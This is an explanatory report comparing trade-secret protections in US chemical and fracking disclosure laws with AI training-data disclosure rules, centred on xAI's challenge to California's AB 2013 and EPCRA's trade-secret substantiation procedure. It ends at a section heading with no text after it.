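# Trade Secrets and Mandatory Disclosure: Lessons from Chemical and Fracking Rules for AI Training Data

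## Trade secrets, disclosure laws and AI training data

A mandatory disclosure law requires companies to publish information they would otherwise keep private, or to give it to a public authority. Food packets list their ingredients because of such a law. In the United States, similar laws make factories report the hazardous chemicals they store, and many states make oil and gas companies list the chemicals they pump into each well. Since 2025, disclosure laws have also covered artificial intelligence. The European Union and California now require developers to publish a summary of their training data, which is the text, images, code, human feedback and other material used to build an AI model.

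Companies nearly always object that the information these laws cover is a trade secret. Chemical manufacturers have made this argument for decades, and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, made it in a December 2025 lawsuit against California's training-data law, AB 2013. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public."

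### What makes information a trade secret

A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The federal definition (U.S. Code, 2021) covers all kinds of business, scientific and technical information, including formulas and compilations. A recipe or a list of data sources can qualify.

*Trade Secret—Defined*, a Ninth Circuit model jury instruction, sets out a three-part definition that federal judges in the western states can give to juries. First, the information must be secret, meaning that people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. Second, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. Third, its secrecy must give it actual or potential economic value.

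A trade secret claim must pass all three tests. A drilling additive fails on secrecy if a competitor could easily identify it in a laboratory, even if its maker spent heavily on locks and contracts. A formula fails on protection if the firm emails it to customers without a confidentiality agreement. The names of a company's office cleaners fail on value if they are worth nothing to a rival, however carefully the company guards them.

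An inventor obtains a patent by publishing the invention, and the patent expires. A trade secret needs no registration and lasts as long as it stays secret, so publication ends it. The leading American case on this point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing the health, safety and environmental data it needed to register its pesticides, and it objected when the law allowed the government to release much of the data. The Court reasoned that the right to exclude others is central to this kind of property, so an owner whose secret reaches others has "lost his property interest in the data." It held that this was true even though Monsanto could still use the data to refine its products or win registration abroad, because the secret's value lay in the advantage it gave over competitors.

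The loss of a trade secret is also permanent. If an agency wrongly publishes one, a court may award the owner money, but it cannot make competitors forget what they have read. An agency that wrongly withholds a fact can still publish it a year later, though the public goes without it in the meantime. Much of officials' caution about rejecting secrecy claims, even weak ones, is understandable for this reason.

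US agencies also use the broader term confidential business information (CBI) for company information, including trade secrets, that they hold and may not publish. *‘Trade Secrets’ Keep Journalists, Public in the Dark* (2026), a September opinion column from the Society of Environmental Journalists, still called CBI a major obstacle to public knowledge of environmental threats.

### Who needs the information

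A disclosure law has three audiences, and they need different amounts of detail. The public wants to know what a nearby plant stores or which of two products to trust. Regulators need enough to check that companies obey the law and to decide whether to act. Specialists, such as doctors and researchers, often need the exact facts. A neighbour may be content to learn that a fluid contains "a solvent", but a doctor treating someone who swallowed it needs to know which one.

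The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), a federal law on hazardous chemicals at industrial sites, gives different audiences different information in this way. *EPCRA Section 322*, a chapter of guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes the rules. A plant that claims a chemical's identity as a trade secret may leave the name off most of its reports, but it must give the chemical's generic class instead. It must also send EPA the real name and its reasons for keeping it secret. Doctors and nurses can obtain the name under a separate provision. Anyone who asks can learn the chemical's adverse health effects, even if the name is secret.

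Fire departments and local emergency planners receive only the version without the chemical's name, although they would respond to an accident. EPA explains that state and local planning bodies may include members of the public and industry, which would make a secret hard to protect. A state governor may ask EPA for the full version but may share it only with state employees.

Supporters of disclosure in fracking had the same audiences in mind. Fracking, or hydraulic fracturing, frees oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock at high pressure. The fluid is mostly water, with sand to hold the cracks open and a small share of chemical additives, some hazardous. The Congressional Research Service's *Hydraulic Fracturing*, a 2013 briefing for members of Congress, summarizes the supporters' argument that disclosing the chemicals in each well would help health professionals respond to emergencies,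 researchers study health effects, and regulators test water before drilling so they could trace any later contamination. Some additive manufacturers replied that disclosure would reveal their formulas to competitors.

Secrecy makes groundwater contamination harder to trace, though its effect is hard to separate from other factors. The Congressional Research Service's *Hydraulic Fracturing and Safe Drinking Water Act Regulatory Issues* lists the confidentiality of some fracking compounds among the reasons investigators struggle to find the source of contamination, along with complex geology and the lack of earlier water tests. Where regulators did find a cause, it was typically a faulty well casing, a problem in operating the well or a surface spill, rather than the fracturing itself.

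### How the chemical laws arose

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, the first of the modern chemical laws, dealt mainly with disclosure to the regulator. It let EPA require manufacturers to test their chemicals, keep records and report what they knew about effects on health and the environment. EPA could publish trade secrets only in some circumstances.

In 1984, a cloud of methyl isocyanate escaped from a plant in Bhopal, India, and killed or severely injured more than 2,000 people, according to EPA's *What is EPCRA?* A serious leak at a sister plant in West Virginia followed soon afterwards. Workers and residents in several American states were already demanding to know what chemicals they lived beside, and Congress responded in 1986 by passing EPCRA, which was meant to inform communities as well as officials. Companies had to tell state and local bodies what chemicals they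 stored and in what quantities. Some also had to report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they released into air, water and land, and EPA put those figures in a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. EPA's *EPCRA Milestones Through the Years* lists community members, researchers and investors among the database's users.

Federal law, by contrast, largely does not cover fracking. The Safe Drinking Water Act regulates the injection of fluids underground, but for decades EPA did not apply it to fracking. An environmental group challenged that position over gas wells in Alabama, and in 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court ruled that fracking there was plainly underground injection. EPA then studied fracking in coal seams and reported in 2004 that the risk to drinking water was small, except where companies used diesel fuel. In the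 Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress removed fracking from the law's definition of underground injection, except when companies use diesel fuel.

The exemption concerned permits and well standards more than ingredient lists, but in 2013 the Congressional Research Service found no federal law that required detailed disclosure of what a fracking fluid contained. The safety sheets that employers must keep for workers came closest, but they could omit a chemical's identity in some circumstances. Bills to require disclosure nationwide failed in Congress.

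The states therefore acted, and Wyoming adopted its rule in 2010. According to a summary by the Louisiana Department of Natural Resources (2011), companies had to disclose every additive and the names and concentrations of the chemicals, but the state kept trade secrets confidential. Wyoming's officials also hoped to calm fears about water and forestall federal regulation. A report relayed by the Society of Environmental Journalists in December 2010 noted that companies had complained little, after years of arguing that their recipes were secrets worth millions of dollars. Their muted response is limited evidence against that argument, because the rule still let them keep confidential what they could claim as a trade secret.

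Other states followed quickly. When the Western Organization of Resource Councils' *Coming Clean* appeared in April 2011, only Arkansas and Wyoming required reports that the public could read. By March 2013, at least 15 states had a fracking disclosure rule. Fewer than half of those rules required companies to post the information directly on FracFocus, an online registry opened in 2011 where operators list the chemicals used in each well.

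The registry grew quickly in its first two years. EPA (2015) found that between January 2011 and February 2013, 428 operators reported 692 different ingredients for nearly 39,000 wells in 20 states. The ingredient count omits anything operators withheld as confidential, because EPA included an ingredient only if it could verify its CAS number, the unique number that identifies a chemical substance.

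### What developers would have to reveal

The AI equivalent of an ingredient list is a description of a model's training data that covers its sources, quantities, dates, licences, filtering, mixture proportions and human feedback. People want this information for different reasons, and some of the facts could help a competitor more than others.

Information about data sources matters most to copyright owners. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which accompanies the EU's rules, explains that authors and publishers cannot readily enforce their rights without knowing what a developer used. People whose posts or personal details a developer scraped from the web face the same problem. But a rival could use this information to collect the same material. According to the law firm Goodwin's (2026) summary of xAI's complaint,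 developers invest heavily in finding good sources that competitors are not using, and they pay to keep those sources secret.

How much this is worth depends on the source. A developer that trained on a free public archive of web pages has little to protect in the archive's name, since its rivals probably use it as well. An obscure collection that took months to find is another matter. The judge who refused in March 2026 to suspend AB 2013 for xAI saw the same difficulty. PPC Land (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and it had not alleged that its own were unique. (An appeals court heard the company's challenge to his ruling in November.)

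Collection dates help people check whether a model might have been trained on their work. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an illustrator who wonders whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. A summary of the training data may give her a source and a collection period to compare with the date she posted the drawing, though it need not include a searchable list of works. A competitor could learn little from the dates alone, beyond some hint of how long the model took to build.

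Copyright owners also want to know about licences, because a licence shows whether the developer paid. A competitor would learn from the same information which sellers to approach and which exclusive deals to try to outbid. The European Commission requires little detail about licensed data, reasoning that the rightsholders are parties to the agreements and so already know the details. That reasoning is sound for a publisher, but less so for an author whose publisher signed the deal.

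The quantity of training data is how much the developer used, in total or of each type. The mixing proportions are the shares of each type, such as computer code against news or English against Polish, and how often the model sees each part during training. Researchers who study bias and firms that build products on the model want the proportions because a model tends to do worse in languages and on subjects that its training data barely covers. In *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act*, the digital-policy group Open Future counts the data's overall composition among the things people need to know to exercise their rights.

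The proportions of the training mixture are probably the most useful item for a competitor. Developers find a good mixture by trying many, and a rival who knew the proportions could save the computing time those trials take. The European template requires the size of each type of data, such as text or images, only within three very broad ranges, and does not require the exact mix. Wyoming went further with fracking chemicals, requiring their concentrations as well as their names.

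Developers filter raw data before training, for example to remove duplicates, spam, illegal images or personal information. People whose data was in the original collection want to know whether the developer removed it. Safety and bias researchers want to know what else was removed, since a crude filter for offensive language can also remove text by the groups it was meant to protect. But filtering methods are know-how that a competitor can apply to its own data. In Finnegan's *What xAI’s Challenge to California’s Generative AI Disclosure Law Means* (2026), Karthik Kumar, a lawyer not involved in the xAI case, said that details of cleaning and processing could expose a company's competitive strategy. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, xAI argued that rivals who knew its sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods might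 replicate its training strategy.

Human feedback comes late in training, when people rate or rewrite a model's answers and the developer trains the model on the results. Safety researchers want to know what the raters rewarded, because that shapes what the model will refuse and how readily it flatters users. Users want to know whether their own conversations went into the training. A competitor with the raters' instructions could imitate how the model responds without running the experiments behind it. The European rules cover this stage as well as the earlier ones, along with distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output.

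The evidence for all these competitive harms is thin so far. It comes largely from xAI's court papers and lawyers' comments on them, and nobody has measured what a rival gained from a published summary. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries under the same law without suing. But those summaries were very general, so the harm from a fuller one remains unknown.

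Chemical law also has a remedy that is harder to apply to training data. When a plant withholds the name of a substance, officials can still tell neighbours how it affects the lungs. A general description of a dataset would not tell a photographer whether a developer copied her pictures, and that may be the very fact the company wants to keep secret.

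## When a government may force a company to reveal a trade secret

A company that objects to a disclosure law can ask a court to strike it down. In the United States, its main argument comes from the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The clause applies to both the states and the federal government.

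To win a claim under the Takings Clause, a company must show that the information is a trade secret, and therefore property, that it had good reason to expect the government to leave the information secret, and that the law destroys the secret's value without payment. The clause requires only that the government pay, so the public can still receive the information even if the company wins.

### Syrup labels and pesticide data

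In *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld a Kansas rule that required makers of mixed syrups to print the percentage of each ingredient on the label. Corn Products, which sold a table syrup made from corn syrup, molasses and sorghum, had complained that the label would give away its recipe. The Court held that nobody has a constitutional right to sell goods without giving buyers fair information about them, and that a manufacturer's right to secrecy is subject to the state's power to promote fair dealing.

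*Corn Products* helps any government that wants to require an ingredient list, but it predates modern takings law. The Court did not accept until 1922 that a regulation could go so far that it became a taking. However, the Court has not overruled *Corn Products*, and cited it with approval in *Monsanto*, its 1984 ruling on pesticide data.

In that ruling the Court treated the data as property because Missouri law protected them as trade secrets. It then considered what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it gave the data to EPA. The answer depended on when it did so, because Congress had changed the pesticide law twice.

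| When Monsanto filed the data | What the law then provided | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | A promise that EPA would not publish data marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| From October 1, 1978 | Notice that EPA could publish health and safety data | No |

For the earliest data, Monsanto relied on a criminal statute that bars federal officials from disclosing trade secrets without legal authority. The Court read that statute as a rule for officials that did not guarantee companies confidentiality. It added that pesticides had long been a matter of public concern and regulation, so a manufacturer should have foreseen that the government might release the data.

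After October 1978, Monsanto knew that it could sell a pesticide only with a federal registration, and that its safety data might be published if it registered. The Court considered this a voluntary exchange, which was acceptable as long as the condition was rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Congress had also limited the disclosure, since the law still generally protected manufacturing processes.

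Only the data from the years in between supported a takings claim, because the government had made an explicit promise and then broken it. Even then, Monsanto could not keep the data secret, because the Court overturned a lower court's order that had stopped EPA from using the new rules. The company could only seek payment afterwards.

### Cigarette ingredients by brand

Massachusetts later relied on *Monsanto* and lost. A 1996 state law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients they added to each brand, in descending order of quantity. The state health department could publish the lists if it found that this could reduce health risks. Cigarette makers already gave the federal government a list of additives, but that list did not identify the company or the brand.

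In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston ruled for the companies, though its judges did not all give the same reasons. The lead opinion applied three factors from *Penn Central*, a 1978 Supreme Court case: the law's economic impact, its interference with the owner's reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. Brand-by-brand lists would help rivals copy valuable recipes. Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets, so the companies could expect it to continue. The state could point to only a possible benefit to public health.

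Massachusetts argued that the tobacco companies, like Monsanto, had accepted disclosure as a condition of doing business. The lead opinion rejected this argument because Monsanto had received a federal registration in return for its data, while the tobacco companies received only permission to keep selling an ordinary lawful product.

The Boston ruling is hard to reconcile with *Corn Products*, in which the syrup maker also received only the right to keep selling. The ruling binds federal courts only in part of New England and in Puerto Rico, and judges elsewhere may or may not find it persuasive. The tobacco lists were also far more specific than the summaries that AI laws require.

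### xAI's property claim

xAI filed its suit against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. AB 2013 asks for a "high-level summary" that covers twelve topics. The next day the company posted a short summary of its own. It said that this gave away no secrets, but that the state might well find it inadequate.

California replied that xAI had no standing to sue because it had suffered no harm a court could remedy. PPC Land reports that Judge Jesus Bernal rejected this argument because xAI had complied only in part and plainly did not want to disclose more, and the state had declined to rule out enforcement. This was the only point xAI won.

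On January 16, 2026, xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have suspended enforcement against it during the case. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of the company's datasets and in its methods for cleaning them. To show that it protects these secrets, xAI described confidentiality agreements, restricted storage, and access that expires when a project ends.

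In its motion, xAI offers two theories of why AB 2013 takes this property. The more ambitious is that the law appropriates the owner's right to exclude others, so a court need not weigh anything else. For this theory, xAI relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a California regulation that let union organizers onto farms. The other theory uses the *Penn Central* factors, as the tobacco companies did.

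xAI's argument about its expectations is strongest for its older models. It says it began investing in early 2023, before a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and the law covers models released as far back as January 2022. Sokhansanj agrees that this retroactive reach could strengthen the claim. The first two versions of Grok came out before the governor signed the law in September 2024. Grok-3 and Grok-4 followed in 2025, when xAI already knew about the law. Under the reasoning of *Monsanto*, its expectations are much weaker for data it gathered after the signing.

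*Monsanto* is an imperfect match for xAI's case, however, because xAI did not hand over data in return for a licence, and AB 2013 requires it to publish information on its own website. In this respect, xAI is more like the cigarette makers. It also cites a 2017 Supreme Court statement that states do not have unlimited power to define property rights and expectations, so advance notice of a disclosure rule may not fully protect the state. California's best answer is that it never promised AI developers that their secrets would be exempt from regulation. Its trade-secret statute lets owners sue people who steal their secrets, but it does not guarantee that the legislature will never require disclosure.

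Judge Bernal did not have to resolve this, because he found that xAI had not yet identified a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, requires a claimant to describe its secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field. xAI instead described the industry. In its motion, for example, it wrote that some developers might collect legal texts from obvious court websites and others from less obvious archives, but it did not allege that it had done either. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge wrote that the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" made it difficult to find in its favour.

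xAI might reply that it cannot describe a secret in a public court file without losing it. Courts have a routine answer to that problem, which is to let a party file under seal. The company's own motion points to court orders that protect training data in copyright suits against AI developers, such as *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. Those orders are good evidence that judges regard the data as commercially sensitive. They also let the other side's lawyers inspect what a developer wants to keep from the public.

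A Ninth Circuit ruling of July 2026 makes the company's task a little harder. In *Comet v. XP Power* (described in Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Holds DTSA Plaintiffs Must Prove Their Trade Secrets Were Not*), the court reversed a $40 million verdict because the trial judge had made the defendant prove that the information was easy to discover, when federal trade-secret law requires the owner to prove that it was not. The dispute was between two companies, but xAI relies partly on the same federal statute to show that its dataset information is property.

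Much also depends on what the state demands in practice. Sokhansanj points out that if the attorney general accepts summaries as general as those OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted, xAI will probably have to show that compliance would harm it in a way that it did not harm those companies.

### Compelled speech

xAI's free-speech claim came closer to success. The First Amendment protects a speaker's right to stay silent as well as to speak, and this covers facts as well as opinions. But a government requires people to state facts all the time, on tax returns, medicine bottles and share offerings. Courts therefore apply tests of different severity to different kinds of compelled speech, and much of the case turns on which one applies to a training-data summary.

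Under strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. An intermediate test, named after *Central Hudson* (1980), applies to many rules on commercial speech. It requires the state to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

The easiest test for a government to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that possibility. Under this test, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services, as long as the rule is reasonably related to the state's interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

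xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that commercial speech means speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement, and that a dataset summary proposes nothing. It also relies on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law on social media. That law made companies report how they moderated controversial kinds of content.

A coalition of scholars and civil-society groups led by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) answered these points in a brief supporting California. The coalition notes that the Supreme Court said commercial speech is "usually" defined as a proposal to do business, and that xAI left "usually" out of its quotation. Courts also treat nutrition labels as commercial speech, even though food companies have no commercial wish to advertise saturated fat either. The coalition distinguishes the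 social-media law, which made companies express views on what counts as objectionable content, from AB 2013, which requires them to disclose how large a dataset is and where it came from.

That distinction is weakest for two of California's items, which require more than a plain fact. A developer must describe how its datasets further the system's intended purpose, and why it cleaned or modified them. The coalition answers that there is no controversy about why developers clean data. That is probably true of removing duplicates, but less clearly true of filters that remove political or religious material, where an explanation could reveal an editorial view.

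xAI has a further argument about viewpoint. AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security, aircraft or national defence, and the company says that California is favouring some ideas over others. It also quotes a legislative document about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" as proof that the state wants to influence what models say. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), which reprints much of the order, Judge Bernal found that the phrase came from a labour federation that supported the bill. He saw nothing in the statute itself that tried to control a model's output.

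The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because they give customers information about a product they may use. He drew on *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision on an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on their prices. He then chose the intermediate test over *Zauderer*. He wrote that he might have been inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but that the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising and that xAI had not misled anyone.

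California's supporters say this was too cautious. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), a dispute over a notice that mobile-phone shops had to give customers, the Ninth Circuit held that *Zauderer* also covers disclosures unrelated to preventing deception. Several other appeals courts agree. xAI replies that the Supreme Court has never gone that far. The Supreme Court has not settled the question, so companies will probably keep bringing such cases whatever the Ninth Circuit decides.

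Under the intermediate test, the state must justify the usefulness of what it asks for. xAI says that customers care how well a model performs, and that they learn far more from published test results than from a list of inputs. It already publishes such results for its models. Judge Bernal thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use information about training data. Someone who wanted medical answers, for instance, might want to know whether the developer had used medical data.

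Performance tests also don't show what a model was trained on, and a parent may object to a model built on a collection known to contain images of child abuse, however well it performs. But the judge accepted that evidence might later show that general summaries do little for consumers, or that the law requires more than necessary. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, but that was not enough for an injunction.

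Finally, xAI argues that AB 2013 is too vague for anyone to obey with confidence. The statute does not define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of topics is not exhaustive, so xAI says it cannot tell whether to write 100 words or 100 pages. The judge was not persuaded, partly because xAI easily used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint. He left open whether the law covers only training data or also other data used in development.

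### What the refused injunction left undecided

A preliminary injunction is an exceptional order that a court makes before it has heard the evidence. xAI had to show that it would probably win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that this harm outweighed any harm to the state, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Judge Bernal ruled only on the first requirement, finding on March 4, 2026 that xAI had not yet met it. His order did not decide whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

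xAI can still collect evidence, describe its secrets in detail and ask again, or take the case to trial. It would still need to explain what is unusual about its data, and California would still need to produce evidence that people use the summaries.

The district court has paused the case while the Ninth Circuit considers xAI's appeal, No. 26-1591. In May, xAI argued that the judge's ruling was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). California answered in July that the law concerned "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The state also said that xAI had still not named a trade secret it would have to publish. In its September reply, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

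The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair because the list of topics is open-ended, but a judge's question does not reliably predict her vote. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and AB 2013 remained in force.

The effects of a ruling for xAI would depend on its grounds. If the court found a taking or struck the law down for vagueness, legislators elsewhere could probably draft their laws to avoid the problem. A holding that strict scrutiny applies would be much more serious. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* notes that it could threaten nearly every kind of disclosure law, including the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Even the intermediate test would give companies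 a better basis for suits that delay such laws. xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, also sued Colorado over its AI law in April.

Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit recently let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and on financial risks from climate change. A court could similarly uphold some of AB 2013's twelve disclosure topics and block others, with dates and size ranges more likely to survive than explanations of purpose.

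### Federal override and European law

Congress could end the dispute over California's AB 2013 by overriding state AI laws, but no federal effort has displaced the law so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and telling officials to identify laws whose disclosure requirements might violate the First Amendment. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so its main effect on AB 2013 is the risk of another lawsuit. The appeal already before the Ninth Circuit is a more immediate threat.

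European trade-secret law leaves companies less room to object. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 treats disclosure as lawful where EU or national law requires it, and preserves rules that make companies reveal secrets to the public or to authorities in the public interest. A developer therefore cannot use the directive to refuse to provide the training-data summary that the AI Act requires. It could still argue that a particular demand is disproportionate, since the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business. The AI Act reduces the risk of such a challenge by requiring a summary that is broad in scope rather than technically detailed, with due regard for trade secrets.

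### What legislators can learn

Legislators can remove much of the basis for a takings claim by giving notice. If a law applies only to models released after a stated date, or to data collected after it, a company has time to decide what to collect and whether to enter the market. AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, which gave xAI its best argument that the law upset its expectations. The early date also gave the public summaries of old models that, as xAI points out, many consumers no longer use. A legislature that wants to cover older models could ask for less detail about them.

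General descriptions are safer to require than exact ones because they are less likely to contain a trade secret. The Massachusetts cigarette law failed because it required lists specific enough to help a rival copy a brand. But a general requirement can be hard to follow if nobody knows how general it is, so xAI's vagueness claim has some force. A fixed form with size bands and defined terms, like the European template, makes clear when a developer has disclosed enough. The form should require facts and leave out the developer's reasons, unless those reasons are worth a harder legal fight over compelled speech.

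It would also help if legislators recorded who needs each item they require companies to disclose. AB 2013 contains no statement of purpose, so the parties are now using committee papers to argue about its aims. In the tobacco case, a possible benefit was not enough to justify the loss of valuable secrets, and Judge Bernal left room for xAI to argue that the summaries are not useful. Evidence collected from illustrators, hospitals or other users before the vote would be more persuasive than examples a lawyer offers afterwards.

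The other safeguard is a confidential channel that gives the regulator details the public does not receive. xAI complains that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark anything as confidential, unlike statutes under which officials decide case by case whether the public needs a secret. California's AI safety law, SB 53, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj describes such provisions as a safety valve but adds that they may weaken transparency.

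A legislature should be careful about how much secrecy it promises through such a channel. In *Monsanto*, the government faced possible liability only for the data it had received under an explicit guarantee of confidentiality. If regulators may later need to publish confidential information, for example because a danger has emerged, the law should state the conditions for doing so before any company files.

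## Making a secrecy claim and justifying it

A disclosure law that protects trade secrets must specify what a company has to do to keep one. The most lenient rule lets a company leave the item out and say nothing more. Section 322 of EPCRA is much stricter, because a plant must send EPA the chemical's secret name and written reasons for withholding it from the public, which lawyers call the substantiation.

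The plant may withhold only the chemical's specific identity, which means its name, CAS number and anything else that reveals exactly which substance it is. The quantity stays in the public report. The generic class that replaces the name must describe the chemical's structure. The plant cannot claim secrecy in the emergency notice it must give after an accidental release.

A claim must meet four criteria:

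1. The company has told nobody except public officials, local emergency planners, its employees and people bound by a confidentiality agreement. It also takes reasonable steps to protect the secret and will continue to do so.
2. No other federal or state law requires the information to be public.
3. Disclosure is likely to cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position.
4. Competitors could not readily discover the chemical by reverse engineering, such as by analysing the company's products or waste.

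EPCRA's criteria are narrower than the ordinary definition of a trade secret because they require likely and substantial harm rather than just potential economic value.

### One claim, worked through

Suppose a textile dye factory adds an amine, one of a large family of nitrogen compounds, during one reaction. Any supplier sells this amine, but only the factory knows that it raises the yield of this dye. The factory washes the amine out before selling the dye. Because the factory stores several tonnes of the amine, it must list the chemical on the hazardous chemical inventory it files by March 1 each year.

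The factory prepares full and public versions of both the inventory and the substantiation form. Both versions of the inventory must cover all the chemicals the factory reports, not only the secret one, according to EPA's *Tier II Trade Secret Package Must Include All Chemicals Subject to Reporting*. The full versions give the amine's name and CAS number, which the public versions replace with "Amine compound". EPA's *Instructions for Completing the EPCRA Trade Secret Substantiation Form* (2024) add that a company with several secret amines should number them so that readers can tell them apart.

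The factory then answers six questions from the federal regulation, which is available online as eCFR's *Trade Secrecy Claims*. The answers below are invented for this example.

| Subject of the question | The factory's answer | A fact that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Measures to protect the secret | Coded drums and restricted recipe files, which will continue | Anyone on site can read the recipe |
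| Disclosure to people not bound to secrecy | None | A sales engineer named the amine to a customer |
| Government bodies that know the name | The state air regulator, under a confidentiality claim | An earlier permit application named it with no such claim |
| How the company uses the chemical, and why rivals would want to know | It raises the yield of one dye, and no patent or article links it to the company | The company's own published patent describes the step |
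| The harm from disclosure | Rivals could match its yield and undercut its price | The saving is too small to affect prices |
| How easily rivals could identify it | The dye contains none, and the waste water holds traces among many similar compounds | A routine laboratory test finds it in the dye |

None of the questions deals directly with the second criterion, whether another law already makes the information public. The question about government bodies comes closest.

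As the example shows, an ordinary chemical can still qualify, because the secret may be that this company uses it for this purpose. The factory's answers may therefore contain secrets too. It can delete these from the public version of the form if it marks them and certifies that they are confidential. Anything it fails to mark becomes public.

The owner or a senior manager signs both versions of the form. If the factory sends the full versions to state or local bodies by mistake, its claim is no longer valid. The factory must also refile the form every year, even if nothing has changed, according to EPA's *Substantiation Form Requirements for Tier II Trade Secret Reporting*.

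EPA does not have to approve the claim first. It treats the name as confidential as soon as it receives the claim, unless it later decides otherwise. It reviews the claim only if a member of the public petitions for the name or the agency opens a review itself. In a review, EPA first assumes that all the company's answers are true and considers whether they would establish a trade secret. If they would, the company has 30 days to send evidence. EPA must decide a petition within nine months, and the losing side can go to court.

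Congress set the penalty for a frivolous claim at $25,000 per claim, and the eCFR now lists it as $71,545 after adjustments for inflation. EPA can impose it only after reviewing a claim, rejecting it and finding it frivolous, so the threat depends on somebody starting a review.

### How many companies make claims

Few companies use the procedure. EPA's *Trade Secret Claims for Community Right-to-Know and Emergency Planning (Renewal)*, a supporting statement from 2022, reports 269 claims for 2018, 301 for 2019 and 279 for 2020. Nearly all concerned the chemical inventories, and only 6, 6 and 13, respectively, concerned the Toxics Release Inventory.

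Challenges are even rarer. The public has filed two petitions in the programme's history, one in 1989 about a single claim and one in 1990 about ten claims from one facility. EPA carried out no complex reviews in the three years before the 2022 statement, and said it had not initiated reviews of inventory claims. It does check that packages are complete, and companies sometimes withdraw obviously weak claims after an informal exchange with the agency.

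The number of claims has since risen sharply. In December 2025 EPA was still planning for 283 claims a year, the average for 2018 to 2020, according to *EPA Seeks Comments on Trade Secret Paperwork Renewal* (2025) from PRIA, a service that summarizes federal notices. Six months later, PRIA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) reported a revised EPA estimate of 55 claiming facilities and 7,021 hours of paperwork a year. EPA attributes the increase of 4,332 hours to companies filing more claims for 2023 and 2024. If EPA still allows 9.5 hours per claim, as it did in 2022, the new total implies about 739 claims a year, or 13 for each facility.

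These numbers are small compared with the number of reports. A claim covers one chemical at one facility for one year, so dividing claims by facilities would be misleading. EPA's *Agency Information Collection Request* (2026) counts 471,787 respondents to the rules on chemical lists and inventories, about 3,000 of which are state and local bodies. The 55 facilities that made claims are about one in 8,500 of the rest.

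Toxics Release Inventory claims can be compared directly with reports, because a claim and a standard report each cover one chemical at one plant. EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Reporting* projects about 84,000 reports a year, 78,156 of them on the standard form and the rest on a shorter one. Even in 2020, the year with the most claims of the three, companies kept the chemical's name secret in fewer than one report in 6,000.

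### Whether written reasons deter weak claims

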